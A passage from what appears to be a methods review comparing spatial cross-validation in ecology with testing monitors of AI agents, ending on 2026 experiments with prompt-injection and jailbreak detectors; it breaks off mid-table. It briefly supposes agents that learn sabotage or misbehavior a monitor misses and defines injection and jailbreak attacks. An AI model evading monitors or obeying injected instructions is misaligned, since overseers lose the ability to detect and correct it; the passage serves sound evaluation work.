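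Once the map is finished, each cell has a fixed error, even if nobody knows what it is, and the map's accuracy is the average squared error over all cells. If a researcher draws cells at random, their average squared error will, over many repetitions, equal the average for the whole map, however the errors are arranged. Some test cells will be right next to a cell used to fit the map, but only as often as the map's cells are in general, so the mix of easy and hard cells is right. The researcher can also calculate a valid confidence interval.

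De Bruin and colleagues think the dispute partly reflects confusion between two meanings of independence. Supporters of blocking want the outcome at a test site to carry no information about the outcomes at fitting sites, which depends on the forest itself. A probability sample requires only that the researcher control the chances of selection. Two neighboring trees can have almost identical biomass and still be independent in this second sense if selecting one did not affect the chance of selecting the other.

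The same reasoning applies to monitors. Suppose a company's monitor processed a million transcripts last month, and the company labels a random sample of them. The error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the monitor's error rate for the month, even if the transcripts came in batches of near-duplicates. The company doesn't have to define types of misbehavior or measure the distance between them.

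This takes a lot of labeling when misbehavior is rare. In the earlier example, 100 of the million transcripts were harmful, and the monitor missed 20 of them. Those 20 are spread among about 950,000 unflagged transcripts, so reviewers who labeled 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts at random would have about a 2% chance of finding even one miss. Sampling transcripts with moderately high suspicion scores more often, and reducing their weight accordingly, would help. But a type of misbehavior that the monitor does not detect at all may get the same score as ordinary work.

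Wadoux and colleagues concede that mapmakers don't always have the money or time to collect an additional sample. Without one, they say, estimates from random folds may still be close to the true error, but nobody can verify this. Linnenbrink and colleagues accept that a probability sample is ideal but say it is often infeasible, especially for scientists who rely on large databases of whatever observers chose to record.

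More money wouldn't help with future cases, because a kind of misbehavior that doesn't exist yet can't be sampled. A sample of last month's traffic gives a sound estimate for last month. To use that estimate as a forecast, the company has to assume that the mix of behavior won't change, which is doubtful when new kinds of misbehavior may appear.

### Two definitions of the true error

Roberts and colleagues defined accuracy as how well a model predicts other landscapes, while Wadoux and colleagues defined it as how well the model predicts the rest of the same landscape. Neither group tested its preferred method against the other's definition, so their results don't contradict each other.

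The two-level model of ratings gives both results at once. It had 10 types of misbehavior, 20 examples of each, and equal variance between and within types. The table adds a case in which one future transcript in five belongs to a new type and the developer can tell which ones do:

| Future transcripts | True error | Estimate from random split | Estimate from holding out types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
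| All of known types | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| One in five of a new type | 1.26 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| All of new types | 2.11 | 1.05 | 2.12 |

The estimates are the same in every row because they depend only on the benchmark and the split. The top row corresponds to Wadoux and colleagues' evenly spread samples, and there holding out types gives a far too pessimistic estimate. The random split is far too optimistic in the bottom row, which corresponds to Roberts and colleagues' landscapes, and both estimates are wrong in the middle row.

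Wadoux and colleagues consider the defense that spatial cross-validation evaluates the model instead of the map, and reply that nobody has explained what evaluating a model would mean. The artificial landscapes suggest one answer, which is to estimate the error the model would make on a new landscape generated by the same process. That error is well defined, but it isn't the accuracy of the map, and someone who only wants to use the map has no reason to care about it.

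Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, put this in general terms. They treat any method of splitting as a generator of test tasks, where a task T is described by the inputs at a site and by how hard the site is to predict, for example because it is far from the fitting data. If L(T) is the model's loss on a task, then

cross-validation estimates: average of L(T) over the tasks that the split generates

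the user wants: average of L(T) over the tasks that the model will face

The two agree if the mix of tasks is the same in the test as in use. If the mixes differ and the user knows both, the user can multiply each loss by its task's frequency in use divided by that task's frequency in the test. For the middle row of the table, the two estimates get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives the correct value, 0.8 × 1.05 + 0.2 × 2.12 = 1.26.

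Brenning and Suesse checked this on simulated surfaces with 200 observations, using 100 repetitions and two kinds of model. Random folds underestimated the error when observations were clustered or more common at one end of an environmental gradient. Blocks tended to overestimate it, mostly when observations were randomly placed or more common at one end. Matching only the distances between test and fitting sites removed the bias for clustered observations but not for those more common at one end, because the noise was also stronger at one end. Weighting by both distance and environment, with test tasks generated by buffers of varying size, was nearly unbiased in all three cases.

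Weighting fails if the model will face tasks that the split never generates, because there is then no loss to multiply. The user also has to know the future mix of tasks. Brenning and Suesse say this may be difficult when conditions are changing or when the events of interest are rare and extreme, and both are true of AI misbehavior. A developer can estimate the error on held-out types and on known ones, but nobody knows whether new types will make up a fifth of next year's misbehavior or nearly all of it. Reporting both errors is probably more honest than combining them with guessed weights.

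### What the simulations take for granted

All of these simulations assume that the same rules will hold in the future. The 99 other landscapes arranged environments differently, but the species responded to them in the same way. In nature the response can change, for example when a competitor arrives or a population evolves, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that blocking doesn't address this. When Linnenbrink and colleagues reran the Amazon experiment with a region that had no sites for fitting the model, even spatial blocking underestimated the error. Holding out known types of misbehavior could likewise underestimate a monitor's error on new types.

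The simulated landscapes also don't change in response to the model. An agent that developers train against a monitor may learn to misbehave in ways that the monitor misses, and none of the simulations includes a comparable effect.

The maps used as truth in the Amazon and in Europe were produced by models that used satellite data. Their values may follow the predictors more closely than real biomass or soil carbon does, which would tend to make prediction easier. This makes the measured biases a less reliable guide to real forests, but the argument for probability samples still stands because it holds for any map.

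The size of the bias also depends on settings the researchers chose, including the autocorrelation range, the number of sites, the degree of clustering and the flexibility of the model. In the two-level model, reducing the variance between types from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the gap between known and new types from 1.06 to about 0.07. A simulation can show the direction of a given split's error under stated conditions, but a developer has to measure the size of the error for real data on that data.

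## Field studies: maps and wildlife models scored again

Studies on real data usually score a model under two or more splits and compare the results. Nobody knows the model's true error, so even a large drop in score under a blocked split can't by itself show which split is right. Some studies are more useful because they include other evidence.

### Two scores and no outside check

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-validation matters in species distribution models*, modeled where goatfish, a family of coastal bottom-feeders, can live. They gathered 347,222 sighting records and produced good models for 60 species. For each species, they tried a range of settings for model complexity and chose the best by five-fold cross-validation, once with random folds and once with folds made from a five-by-five grid of spatial blocks.

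Random folds and blocks led to different model settings for 57 of the 60 species. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since two random splits of the same records can also favor different settings. On the Boyce index, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well predictions agree with recorded sightings, the models averaged 0.841 with random folds and 0.752 with blocks. These averages come from models with different settings as well as from different tests.

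Models chosen with blocks also predicted about 9% more suitable habitat on average. The two sets of models produced very similar maps of species counts (a correlation of 0.95), and both maps had the most species in the Indo-Australian Archipelago. But the counts differed in more than half of the places where at least one map had any goatfish. Huang and colleagues conclude that the split is an overlooked source of uncertainty and encourage others to run both kinds. They had no independent data to tell them which set of models was better, and they decline to recommend either split.

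A model can also remain useful despite a large drop in measured accuracy. *Mapping the density of giant trees in the Amazon* reports a typical error of 4.8 trees per square kilometer with ordinary cross-validation and 10.5 with a spatial version, and describes both results as satisfactory. Whether the larger error is acceptable depends on how the map will be used.

Kattenborn, Schiefer and colleagues (2022), in *Spatially autocorrelated training and validation samples inflate performance assessment*, removed one complication by scoring the same trained model both ways. They trained a convolutional network, a kind of neural network for images, to outline ten tree species in drone photographs of the Black Forest in Germany. They photographed 47 sites of 100 by 100 meters and cut each site's image into about 1,500 tiles, each roughly 2.6 meters across. One test used tiles from the training sites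 that had been left out of training, and the other used tiles from seven sites not used in training.

They scored the network by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds. F1 was higher on the familiar sites by 27.9% when the network had trained on 10 sites, by 17.7% with 25 sites and by 14.6% with 40. Training on flipped and recolored copies of the tiles, a standard remedy for overfitting, didn't shrink the gap significantly.

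The gap probably narrows because, with more training sites, a new site is more likely to resemble one of them. Extra types barely helped in the two-level model of transcript ratings, but this network can get information about a new site from the trees there.

Kattenborn and colleagues had some reason to expect their network to score only slightly worse on new sites than on familiar ones, because it could use the shape of a tree's crown and branches, which should identify the species in any forest. But it scored much worse on the new sites. A monitor that has learned something real about sabotage could likewise have an inflated score if it is tested only on familiar kinds of sabotage.

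They also state their assumptions. Their figures measure optimism only if performance on unseen sites is the right standard, which they say it is for judging a method that people will use on new images, but not for judging one finished map. This distinction largely avoids the dispute with Wadoux and colleagues, but it means the study measures the gap between two tasks and can't show which task matters.

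### A model with nothing but coordinates

Two widely used maps of carbon in tropical forests had good validation scores but show opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, suspected that the validation was at fault. They couldn't recheck those maps because the maps' data weren't public, so they followed the same general approach with their own data.

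Their dataset covered 191,563 forest plots in 113 logging concessions across five countries, with measurements of 11.8 million trees. They combined the plots into one-kilometer squares and kept the 28,225 that had enough plots and stable forest cover. They then fitted a random forest model using 36 predictors describing satellite reflectance, climate, terrain and soil.

With ten random folds, the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass (R²) was 0.53, where 0 means no relation and 1 is perfect. A second test grouped the squares into 44 clusters, none more than 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14, and the typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. Predicting the average biomass everywhere gives an error of 82, so the 36 predictors helped very little on the held-out clusters.

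Ploton and colleagues ran a second test to try to rule out the possibility that the drop occurred only because the clusters forced the model to extrapolate to unfamiliar climates. They predicted one square at a time after removing every fitting square within a given distance of it, and replaced any test square whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining data. R² was 0.50 with no buffer, about 0.15 at 50 km and nearly zero beyond 100 km. The range check can miss some unfamiliar conditions, because a square can have an ordinary temperature and an ordinary rainfall but an unusual combination of the two. Still, the test makes unfamiliar conditions a less likely explanation for the whole decline.

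The most convincing part of the study is a control in which Ploton and colleagues fitted a second random forest to latitude and longitude alone. It did about as well as the full model at every buffer distance. They also predicted each square's coordinates from the 36 predictors, with a typical error of about 25 km. The predictors evidently identify a place quite precisely, so the model can use the biomass of nearby plots. This is the overfitting to structure that Roberts and colleagues warned about. The usual check, testing the errors for remaining spatial autocorrelation, would have missed it because the errors from the random folds showed none.

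This control doesn't depend on how the blocks are chosen. If a model with 36 predictors does no better than one with only coordinates, its score isn't evidence that the predictors are related to biomass.

The same control, a model given only coordinates, also scored well in two other cases. A global map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) used 73 predictors and had a reported R² of 0.86 with random folds. Ploton and colleagues got 0.80 from the same data with coordinates alone. *Spatial dependence between training and test sets* (Karasiak, Dejoux and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2017 contest to classify land cover from a series of satellite images. The winner used only each pixel's coordinates, not its colors, and got F-scores between 0.90 and 0.98.

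A monitor's developer could run a similar control by training a classifier only on where each transcript came from. Suppose 90% of the transcripts from one coding environment are harmful, compared with 10% from each of the others. A classifier given only the environment's name would be right 90% of the time on a random split. A real monitor's 91% accuracy on that benchmark would then be almost no evidence that it can recognize misbehavior.

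Ploton and colleagues claim less than their title might suggest. They argue that the models behind the published carbon maps probably do no better than interpolating between the measurements, not that the maps are wrong. Interpolation can be quite good close to a plot, so an R² of 0.53 may be a fair estimate for a forest manager who needs biomass a few kilometers from the nearest inventory. For someone interested in the unsampled interior, even 0.14 is too high. The curve of R² against distance is more informative than either number, and the researchers used it to map how much to trust the predictions at each location.

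*Global maps from local data* (Ludwig, Moreno Martínez and colleagues, 2022) describes a second re-examination of the nematode map, which reproduced it along with global maps of potential tree cover and specific leaf area (leaf area relative to dry weight). Linnenbrink and colleagues give scores from the full study, which followed in 2023. For nematodes, R² was 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with spatial cross-validation. For specific leaf area, it was 0.62 and 0.30.

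The nematode map has two scores from random folds, 0.86 in the original work and 0.46 in the reproduction. That difference is larger than the one between random and spatial folds, which means something else in the analysis must matter at least as much as the split, so comparisons between splits are only meaningful within one study.

Ludwig and colleagues attribute the weakness to field samples that cluster in a few regions, combined with large sets of predictors that let a model overfit to those regions. To fix this, they kept only the predictors that helped in regions without samples. This significantly enlarged the area where the models could reasonably apply, without a significant loss of quality where samples were dense. We would expect this result if some of the discarded predictors had mainly identified places, but it doesn't prove that they did.

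### Finding the level at which examples stop being related

If a developer suspects that a random split is too lenient, a series of increasingly strict splits can help them decide what to hold out, as the elk study in Roberts and colleagues' paper shows.

The data were satellite positions of 43 female elk in Alberta, Canada. The model compared the places each elk visited with random points in its home range, to learn which surroundings elk prefer. To score it, the researchers sorted places into classes by predicted preference and checked whether elk in the test data used the higher classes more often. They did this in four ways:

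- testing on the same positions used for fitting
- five random folds, with a fifth of every elk's positions in each
- five folds of whole elk, so that no animal was on both sides
- five folds of whole elk, with no overlap between the home ranges in different folds

The first two splits made the model look outstanding. Holding out whole animals lowered the score noticeably and made it vary much more from fold to fold. Separating the home ranges as well lowered it no further. Roberts and colleagues conclude that holding out whole animals was enough to make the folds independent, since elk with overlapping ranges behaved no more alike than any two elk. The model already had a separate baseline for each animal, a common statistical remedy for repeated measurements, but the first two splits still inflated its score.

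The reasoning is good, but the evidence is somewhat weak. Each fold contained only eight or nine elk and the scores varied a lot, so a small further drop would have been hard to see. All the elk also lived in the same part of Canada, so the study couldn't test whether behavior also differs between landscapes.

The equivalent for a monitor would be to hold out single transcripts, then all transcripts from one agent, then all transcripts from one coding environment. If the score falls at the second step and stays at that lower level at the third, the agent is probably the level that matters for new settings. An unchanged score at one level can't show that the score would hold at the next, so it doesn't replace a test on whole types of misbehavior.

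Kattenborn and colleagues approached the same question by directly measuring how similar image tiles were at different distances. A tile is too complicated for an ordinary variogram, so they trained a second network to compress each one into 200 numbers and compared those, much as one might compare transcripts by their embeddings. Similarity fell steeply over the first 20 meters, where two tiles may show the same tree, and then leveled off. But tiles from the same site remained more alike than tiles from different sites, perhaps because each site had its own light, season and forest structure. A developer who looked only at where the curve flattened might have chosen 20-meter blocks, leaving tiles with the same site's features on both sides of the split.

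Blocks in the biomass study may also have been too small. Ploton and colleagues made their clusters slightly larger than the distance over which biomass was autocorrelated, about 120 km. Their score of 0.14 was close to the score with a buffer of only 50 km, because squares near the edge of a cluster still had fitting data nearby. They infer that some test squares were still within range of the fitting data.

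### A check on neighboring land

Karasiak and colleagues tested their model in another area, which most of these studies couldn't do. They classified forest as coniferous or broadleaf in satellite images of southern France, using 1,972 stands (patches of forest with a fairly uniform composition) of each kind in the department of Hérault. They then applied the full Hérault model to two neighboring departments, Tarn and Aveyron, after removing stands close enough to the Hérault ones to be correlated with them.

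| Test | Pixels classified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Hérault, random halves, whole stands kept together | 93.7% |
| Hérault, one stand of each kind left out at a time | 90.8% |
| The same, without fitting stands within about 20 km | 82.1% |
| Tarn | 80.4% |
| Aveyron | 82.2% |

The buffered score was within two percentage points of the result in both departments, while the other two were 8 to 14 points too high. The researchers set the buffer at the distance where Moran's I for the image values fell to 0.05, which was 19.7 km on average, and didn't choose it to get this agreement.

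Neighboring stands also resemble each other, so keeping each stand's pixels together, as Schratz and colleagues recommend for crop fields, was not enough here. It was still much better than splitting the data pixel by pixel. When pixels from the same stand were in both the training and test sets, the model appeared to be 97.9% accurate after training on only ten stands.

The study also shows that the random score can mislead a team that is collecting more data. When the researchers assigned whole stands to random folds, the score kept rising as they added stands, partly because each test stand had closer neighbors in the fitting data. The buffered score leveled off at about 50 stands. A team that relied on the random score would have kept paying for labels that did little to improve predictions on new land. Something similar could happen to a company that keeps adding transcripts from the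 same few environments to its benchmark.

This is the best evidence among these studies that a blocked score can be the more accurate one, but it comes from one model and two test areas. The neighboring departments were also fairly easy targets, because their main tree species all grow in Hérault and the photographs came from the same satellite on the same dates. For monitors, the equivalent is a known type of misbehavior in a new setting. The agreement might not hold for a forest of unfamiliar species. The check also doesn't show that 82% is the right figure for Hérault itself. Many of the remaining stands there are close to labeled ones, so someone classifying them could reasonably expect higher accuracy.

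## Choosing blocks to match the intended use

A developer who holds out blocks also has to choose their size and shape, the number of folds, whether to leave an empty buffer around the test data, and whether each block should group neighboring places or places with similar conditions.

Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches*, ran about 30,000 cross-validations to compare such settings. They generated 100 artificial landscapes by Roberts and colleagues' recipe and, like them, defined the true error as a model's error on the other 99. They counted an estimate as good if it fell within the middle 90% of the true errors. Each kind of split did best with these settings:

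| Split | Average estimated error | Good estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (True error) | 0.715 | 90% |
| Square blocks, each a ninth of the landscape, with a buffer | 0.738 | 61% |
| Ten clusters of neighboring cells, with a buffer | 0.694 | 60% |
| Discs, with a buffer | 0.718 | 60% |
| Single cells, with a buffer | 0.524 | 7% |
| Random folds | 0.475 | 2% |

Squares, clusters and discs performed almost equally well once the block size and buffer suited the landscape. In the best settings, the center of the test area was 25 to 41% of the landscape's width away from the fitting data, and the outcome was autocorrelated over about 25% of the width. When the blocks were so large that there were only two, each model lost half its data and the estimates were too high. Even the best settings missed the target range in about four out of ten landscapes, so a single blocked score is a rough estimate.

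The poor result for single cells is odd, because Roberts and colleagues had found that buffers around single cells worked well. Part of the reason may be how the error was averaged. Mahoney and colleagues describe cross-validation as averaging the error over folds. If a fold contains one cell, its root-mean-square error is the size of that cell's error, and averaging those sizes gives a lower number than taking the root mean square over all cells together. For example, errors of 1 and 3 average to 2, but their root mean square is 2.24. For bell-shaped errors the average is about 20% lower, which would account for much of the shortfall.

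### Chlorophyll in the Baltic Sea

Those landscapes had an observation in every cell, which real datasets almost never do. Stock (2025), in *Choosing blocks for spatial cross-validation*, tested similar choices on observations as patchy as real ones. His example was chlorophyll a, a pigment that indicates how much algae is in the water. Models can estimate it from the color of the sea in satellite data, but researchers have to fit those models to water samples from research cruises, which go where the scientists on board need to work.

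Stock started with 2,728 places and dates in the Baltic Sea where a water sample had a matching satellite reading. He replaced the measured chlorophyll with artificial values so that he had a value for the whole sea, not only along the cruise routes. These values blended a computer simulation of the Baltic (60%) with existing satellite maps (40%). He then drew 2,000 datasets made up of whole cruises and kept the 1,426 on which every blocking method worked. Each had between 200 and 1,500 observations.

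He fitted three models to each dataset: a straight line using one color ratio, a random forest using five wavelength bands and that ratio, and a second random forest that also used map coordinates. To measure the true error, he tested every model on more than 380,000 pixels chosen at random from across the sea and the full period from 2003 to 2019.

Software generated most of the blocks. They were squares or hexagons from 2 to 300 km across, which Stock sorted into folds at random, in sequence or like a checkerboard. He also made three sets by hand. One used the Baltic's recognized subbasins, and the other two cut the sea into bands from south to north, one with 80 km bands and one with wider bands (200 km in one part of the paper and 300 km in another). The table shows the errors as absolute percentage differences:

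| Model | True error | Random folds | 80 km bands | Best automatic blocks | Wide bands | Subbasins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 40% | 31% | 34% | 35% | 36% | 38% |
| Random forest | 49% | 33% | 40% | 41% | 45% | 47% |
| Random forest with coordinates | 54% | 24% | 30% | 31% | 34% | 37% |

Subbasin blocks gave estimates closest to the true error for all three models. The column for automatic blocks makes them look slightly better than they would in practice, because Stock picked the best settings by comparing their estimates with the true error, which a real user couldn't do.

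Block size mattered most by far, and block shape made little difference. With blocks of at least 200 km, the estimate for the plain random forest was 25% too low with hexagons and 24% too low with squares. The number of folds and the method of assigning blocks to them had similarly small effects.

The right block size also depended on how Stock measured the error, so it can't be chosen from the dataset alone. Random folds only slightly underestimated the straight-line model's root-mean-square error on a logarithmic scale (0.17 against a true 0.18), while the subbasins overestimated it (0.20). For that model, blocks over 200 km gave the closest automatic estimate of the percentage error in 85% of the datasets, but of the root-mean-square error in only 31%.

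Better blocks didn't correct the choice of model either. The straight line was actually the best model in nearly every dataset, and the forest with coordinates was the worst on average. With random folds, the forest with coordinates scored best more than 99% of the time. With subbasins as blocks, it still scored best in over half the datasets by percentage error and in over 80% by root-mean-square error. When Stock compared only the other two models, large blocks led to the correct choice in more than 98% of datasets, compared with 86% or 93% for random folds, depending on the error measure. It seems safer to remove inputs that identify a place before comparing models than to rely on the split to penalize them.

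Stock advises first measuring the distance over which the predictors are autocorrelated, using more than one tool. In the Baltic, the variograms were still rising at 500 km and so didn't indicate a particular block size, while correlograms, which plot Moran's I against distance, leveled off at 200 to 300 km. The next step is to ask whether the model has to predict beyond the well-sampled places, and to use natural regions as blocks if they reflect that task. If neither step determines the block size, Stock suggests trying a range of sizes and watching how the error changes. For the remaining choices, square blocks assigned in sequence to ten folds are reasonable defaults.

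Stock thinks that block size and how evenly the data were sampled explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether blocking matters. One study that found little difference used 75 km blocks because it focused on short distances, and another used thorough sampling of a small area. He is more cautious about blocking in predictor space. Spatial blocks had done better than predictor-space blocks on artificial chlorophyll data like his, but he cites a crop-modeling study by Sweet and colleagues in which clusters in predictor space did best. His own evidence comes from one sea and one variable.

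### Matching distances

Block size is an indirect way to control how far test cases are from the fitting data. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, control it directly with a method called k-fold nearest-neighbor distance matching. It works like this:

1. For every place where the model will make predictions, measure the distance to the nearest fitting site.
2. Test whether the fitting sites are significantly closer to each other than the intended places are to them. If they aren't, use random folds and stop.
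3. Otherwise, group the fitting sites into clusters. Line the clusters up along the direction in which the sites are most spread out, and deal them into folds so that neighboring clusters end up in different folds. Do this for up to 100 different numbers of clusters.
4. For each of these proposals, measure the distance from every test site to the nearest site in another fold.
5. Keep the proposal whose distances are most similar to those from step 1.

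A proposal with few clusters puts test sites far from the fitting data, and one with many clusters behaves much like random folds. To compare distances, the method uses the Wasserstein statistic,

W = ∫ |G\*(r) − G(r)| dr

where G(r) is the share of intended places within distance r of a fitting site, and G\*(r) is the share of test sites within distance r of the fitting data. If both lists have the same length, there is an easier way to get W. Sort each list, subtract one from the other entry by entry, and average the sizes of the differences.

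For a small example, take six forest plots along a straight road, at kilometers 0, 1, 4, 5, 12 and 13. The foresters want predictions at kilometers 8, 9, 16, 17, 18 and 20. The distances from those places to the nearest plot are 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 km. Every plot has another plot 1 km away, so the plots are clearly clustered and random folds won't do. Here are three ways to make two folds:

| Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Distances from test plots to fitting data | W |
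| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 4, 12 | 1, 5, 13 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.17 |
| 0, 1, 12, 13 | 4, 5 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 7, 8 | 0.67 |
| 0, 1, 4, 5 | 12, 13 | 7, 7, 8, 8, 11, 12 | 4.67 |

For the second row, the differences are 0, 0, 1, 0, 2 and 1, which average 4/6, or 0.67. The method would choose this proposal. The first proposal tests the model on places much easier than the intended ones, and the third, which is ordinary spatial blocking with two big blocks, tests it on much harder places.

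Linnenbrink, Milà and their co-authors tried the method on an artificial variable covering Spain and Portugal. They used 100 sites in each of five patterns, from regular to strongly clustered, and repeated each pattern 100 times. The method gave reasonably reliable estimates for all five patterns. Random folds failed when the sites were clustered, and folds based on spatial clusters mostly gave estimates that were too pessimistic. The researchers also scored every proposal evaluated during the method's search, including the bad ones. Proposals with a larger W gave worse estimates, and W explained 60 to 73% of the variation in the estimates' error.

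The method did less well on the map of western European biomass that de Bruin and colleagues had used. W explained only 28% of the variation, and the estimates for strongly clustered sites were too optimistic. The researchers suspect that differences in predictor space also matter over such a large area, but the version they tested uses only distance on the ground.

The number of folds matters more here than it did in the Baltic. At least ten work best for evenly spread sites, but strongly clustered sites may need fewer, because ten folds can't all be large and far apart. Two folds sometimes gave the best match but still overestimated the error, probably because each model had so much less data to train on. The researchers therefore recommend four or five in such cases. They also recommend pooling the errors from all folds before calculating a score, because folds can differ a lot in size.

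Distance matching requires specifying in advance where the model will be used, and the result may no longer hold if that area changes. This requirement is easy to meet when mapping a known forest but very hard to meet for a monitor that has to catch new types of misbehavior.

### Weighting errors instead of moving folds

Another approach is to leave the folds as they are and let some errors count more than others. De Bruin and colleagues estimate how densely the plots cover each part of the map, and weight each plot's squared error by one divided by that density:

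estimated error = √( Σ wᵢeᵢ² / Σ wᵢ )

Here eᵢ is the error at plot i and wᵢ is its weight. One of their patterns put 90% of the plots in 10 of 100 districts. If the districts are equally large, a plot outside those ten represents 81 times as much land as a plot inside them. Suppose the average squared error is 10 inside the ten districts and 20 outside. The unweighted average over plots is 11 because most plots are inside. The average over the map is 19, and the weighted average gives this value.

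De Bruin and colleagues recommend this method for moderate clustering, such as when half the plots are in a fifth of the districts. In that case it was much less biased than spatial blocks. When 90% of the plots were in a tenth of the districts, substantial bias remained, especially for soil carbon. They think better estimates of the sampling density might reduce this bias.

Brenning and Suesse weight test cases by several features at once. They sort the cases into classes by distance to the fitting data and by each environmental variable, then adjust the weights until each class's share of the weighted cases matches its share of the map. This method is called raking, and pollsters use it to adjust a sample to match census totals for age and region. Raking matches one variable's totals at a time, so it doesn't require test cases for every combination of classes.

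They applied this to a map of nitrogen dioxide, a traffic pollutant, in Germany. Half of the 503 monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, and a simple model's errors had three times as much variance in cities as in the countryside. Most of the map is countryside, so the unweighted scores gave too much weight to cities, where prediction is harder. Weighting by distance and environment typically gave error estimates 15 to 35% lower than the other methods. Random folds usually give optimistic estimates, but here they were probably too pessimistic. Nobody knows the true error for Germany, so this conclusion depends on the argument about cities and on Brenning and Suesse's simulations.

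The weights were also very uneven because a few rural stations had to represent most of the country, and the result was only about as precise as an average of 63 equally weighted cases. Adding variables or using finer classes reduces precision further. When Brenning and Suesse added three variables, two of them irrelevant, and used finer classes in one simulation with clustered sites, the equivalent number of cases fell from 58% to 13% of the actual number. The estimates were no less accurate on average there, but a user with few test cases should probably weight by only one or two features.

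They also tried distance matching in predictor space, which is still experimental, and found it biased for every sampling pattern except random sampling. Matching and weighting can work together. *Rethinking Validation for Spatial Machine Learning* (Thinking in spatial patterns) recommends defining where the model will be used, building folds that resemble that setting, and then weighting the errors by how common each kind of condition is in it.

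### The Amazon again, with a region left empty

In 2026, Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation that Wadoux and colleagues had used to criticize spatial cross-validation. They kept the biomass map and the 28 predictors but used four layouts of fitting sites: random, biased (some areas had no sites), clustered, and one where the model had to predict a separate region. They repeated each layout 100 times and compared random folds, spatial blocks, distance matching and a fresh probability sample.

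Distance matching gave reliable estimates for the first three layouts, while random folds did so only for the random one. For all three, spatial blocks put test sites much farther from the fitting data than the mapped locations were, the same fault Wadoux and colleagues had found. Distance matching also avoids the conflict they saw between independence and extrapolation, because it makes the model extrapolate only as much as the map requires and isn't designed to make the test sites independent.

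Every form of cross-validation overestimated performance in the separate region. Spatial blocks and distance matching put test sites much farther from training sites than random folds did, but the new region also had environments that were absent from the existing sites, so no split of those sites could test them. Of the four layouts, the separate region is the most like a new type of misbehavior.

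Linnenbrink and colleagues also warn against using the same folds to choose a model and to report its accuracy, because the chosen model's score then partly results from the search. If there is enough data, they advise creating a separate test set, split by the same logic as the folds.

### Where a score applies

If no split can represent some of the intended cases, the user can at least mark those cases and not quote the score for them. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, do this with the area of applicability, the region where the cross-validation error should hold on average. They begin by putting all the predictors on a common scale and multiplying each by its importance in the fitted model, so that irrelevant ones hardly count. The distance between two cases a and b is then

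d(a, b) = √( Σ wⱼ²(aⱼ − bⱼ)² )

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the scaled values of predictor j and wⱼ is its importance. The dissimilarity index of a new case k is

DIₖ = dₖ / d̄

where dₖ is the distance from k to the nearest fitting case and d̄ is the average distance between fitting cases. An index of 0 means that the new case has the same predictor values as some fitting case. In Meyer and Pebesma's illustration, the nearest fitting case is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. That new case is farther from all the fitting data than two fitting cases typically are from each other.

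To set the cutoff, the user recalculates the index for each fitting case, using the nearest case in a different fold. These values measure how unfamiliar the test cases were during cross-validation, and a new case much more unfamiliar than that is outside the area. The 2020 version sets the cutoff at the 95th percentile of these values. *waywiser* (2023), a guide to software that includes the method, gives the rule published in 2021 as the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles). If those percentiles are 0.2 and 0.4, the cutoff is 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7.

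Meyer and Pebesma ran 972 simulations on an artificial map of Europe. They chose the 95th percentile because, with that choice, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average. In one example with 50 randomly placed sites, the cross-validation error was 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it.

A second example, with 500 sites in 50 clusters, shows why the cutoff has to depend on the folds. Random folds gave an estimated error of 0.021, and the true error inside their area was 0.024. Leaving out whole clusters gave an estimate of 0.039 and a considerably larger area, where the true error was 0.043. Each estimate was about right for its own area, but the estimate from random folds is misleading when quoted for the whole map.

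Cross-validation scores for the new region in the Amazon were also closer to the true error when Linnenbrink and colleagues counted only the predictions inside the area of applicability. However, this leaves the user with no score for predictions outside that area.

The index has weaknesses, several of which Meyer and Pebesma list. It uses only the nearest fitting case, so a single outlier can make all the new cases near it look familiar. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that also counts how many fitting cases lie within the cutoff distance, which would expose this problem. Most of the simulations used random sampling, and in all of them the outcome followed closely from the predictors. When it doesn't, the index will be a poorer guide to the error. The model can also be right about a case outside the area.

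The index also can't detect a change in how the outcome depends on the predictors. A forest that has lost most of its biomass to disease would still be inside the area if its climate and soil were unchanged and no other predictor reflected the loss. A new kind of sabotage would also be inside the area if its transcripts looked like ordinary work to the monitor.

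## Experiments with detectors of malicious prompts

The closest AI research has come to the ecologists' blocked tests is a group of 2026 experiments on detectors of malicious prompts. These monitors read a language model's input, not what an agent does afterwards. They look mainly for prompt injections and jailbreaks. A prompt injection is text meant to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer, often placed in an email or web page that the model has to read. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a model to ignore its safety training, for example by asking it to play a character who has no rules.

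Many datasets of malicious prompts are public, and developers usually pool several of them, so the source dataset is an obvious choice of block. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing is blocked cross-validation with one dataset per block.

### Eighteen datasets, split two ways

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious ones include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and injections planted in emails and tool outputs. The benign ones include emails from the company Enron and ordinary questions to chatbots. The detectors were linear probes on four open language models, and each probe read the activations at the last token of the user's message. Fomin scored every probe with five random folds and again with LODO, after merging two datasets that shared the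 same password task:

| Model | AUC, random folds | AUC, LODO | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
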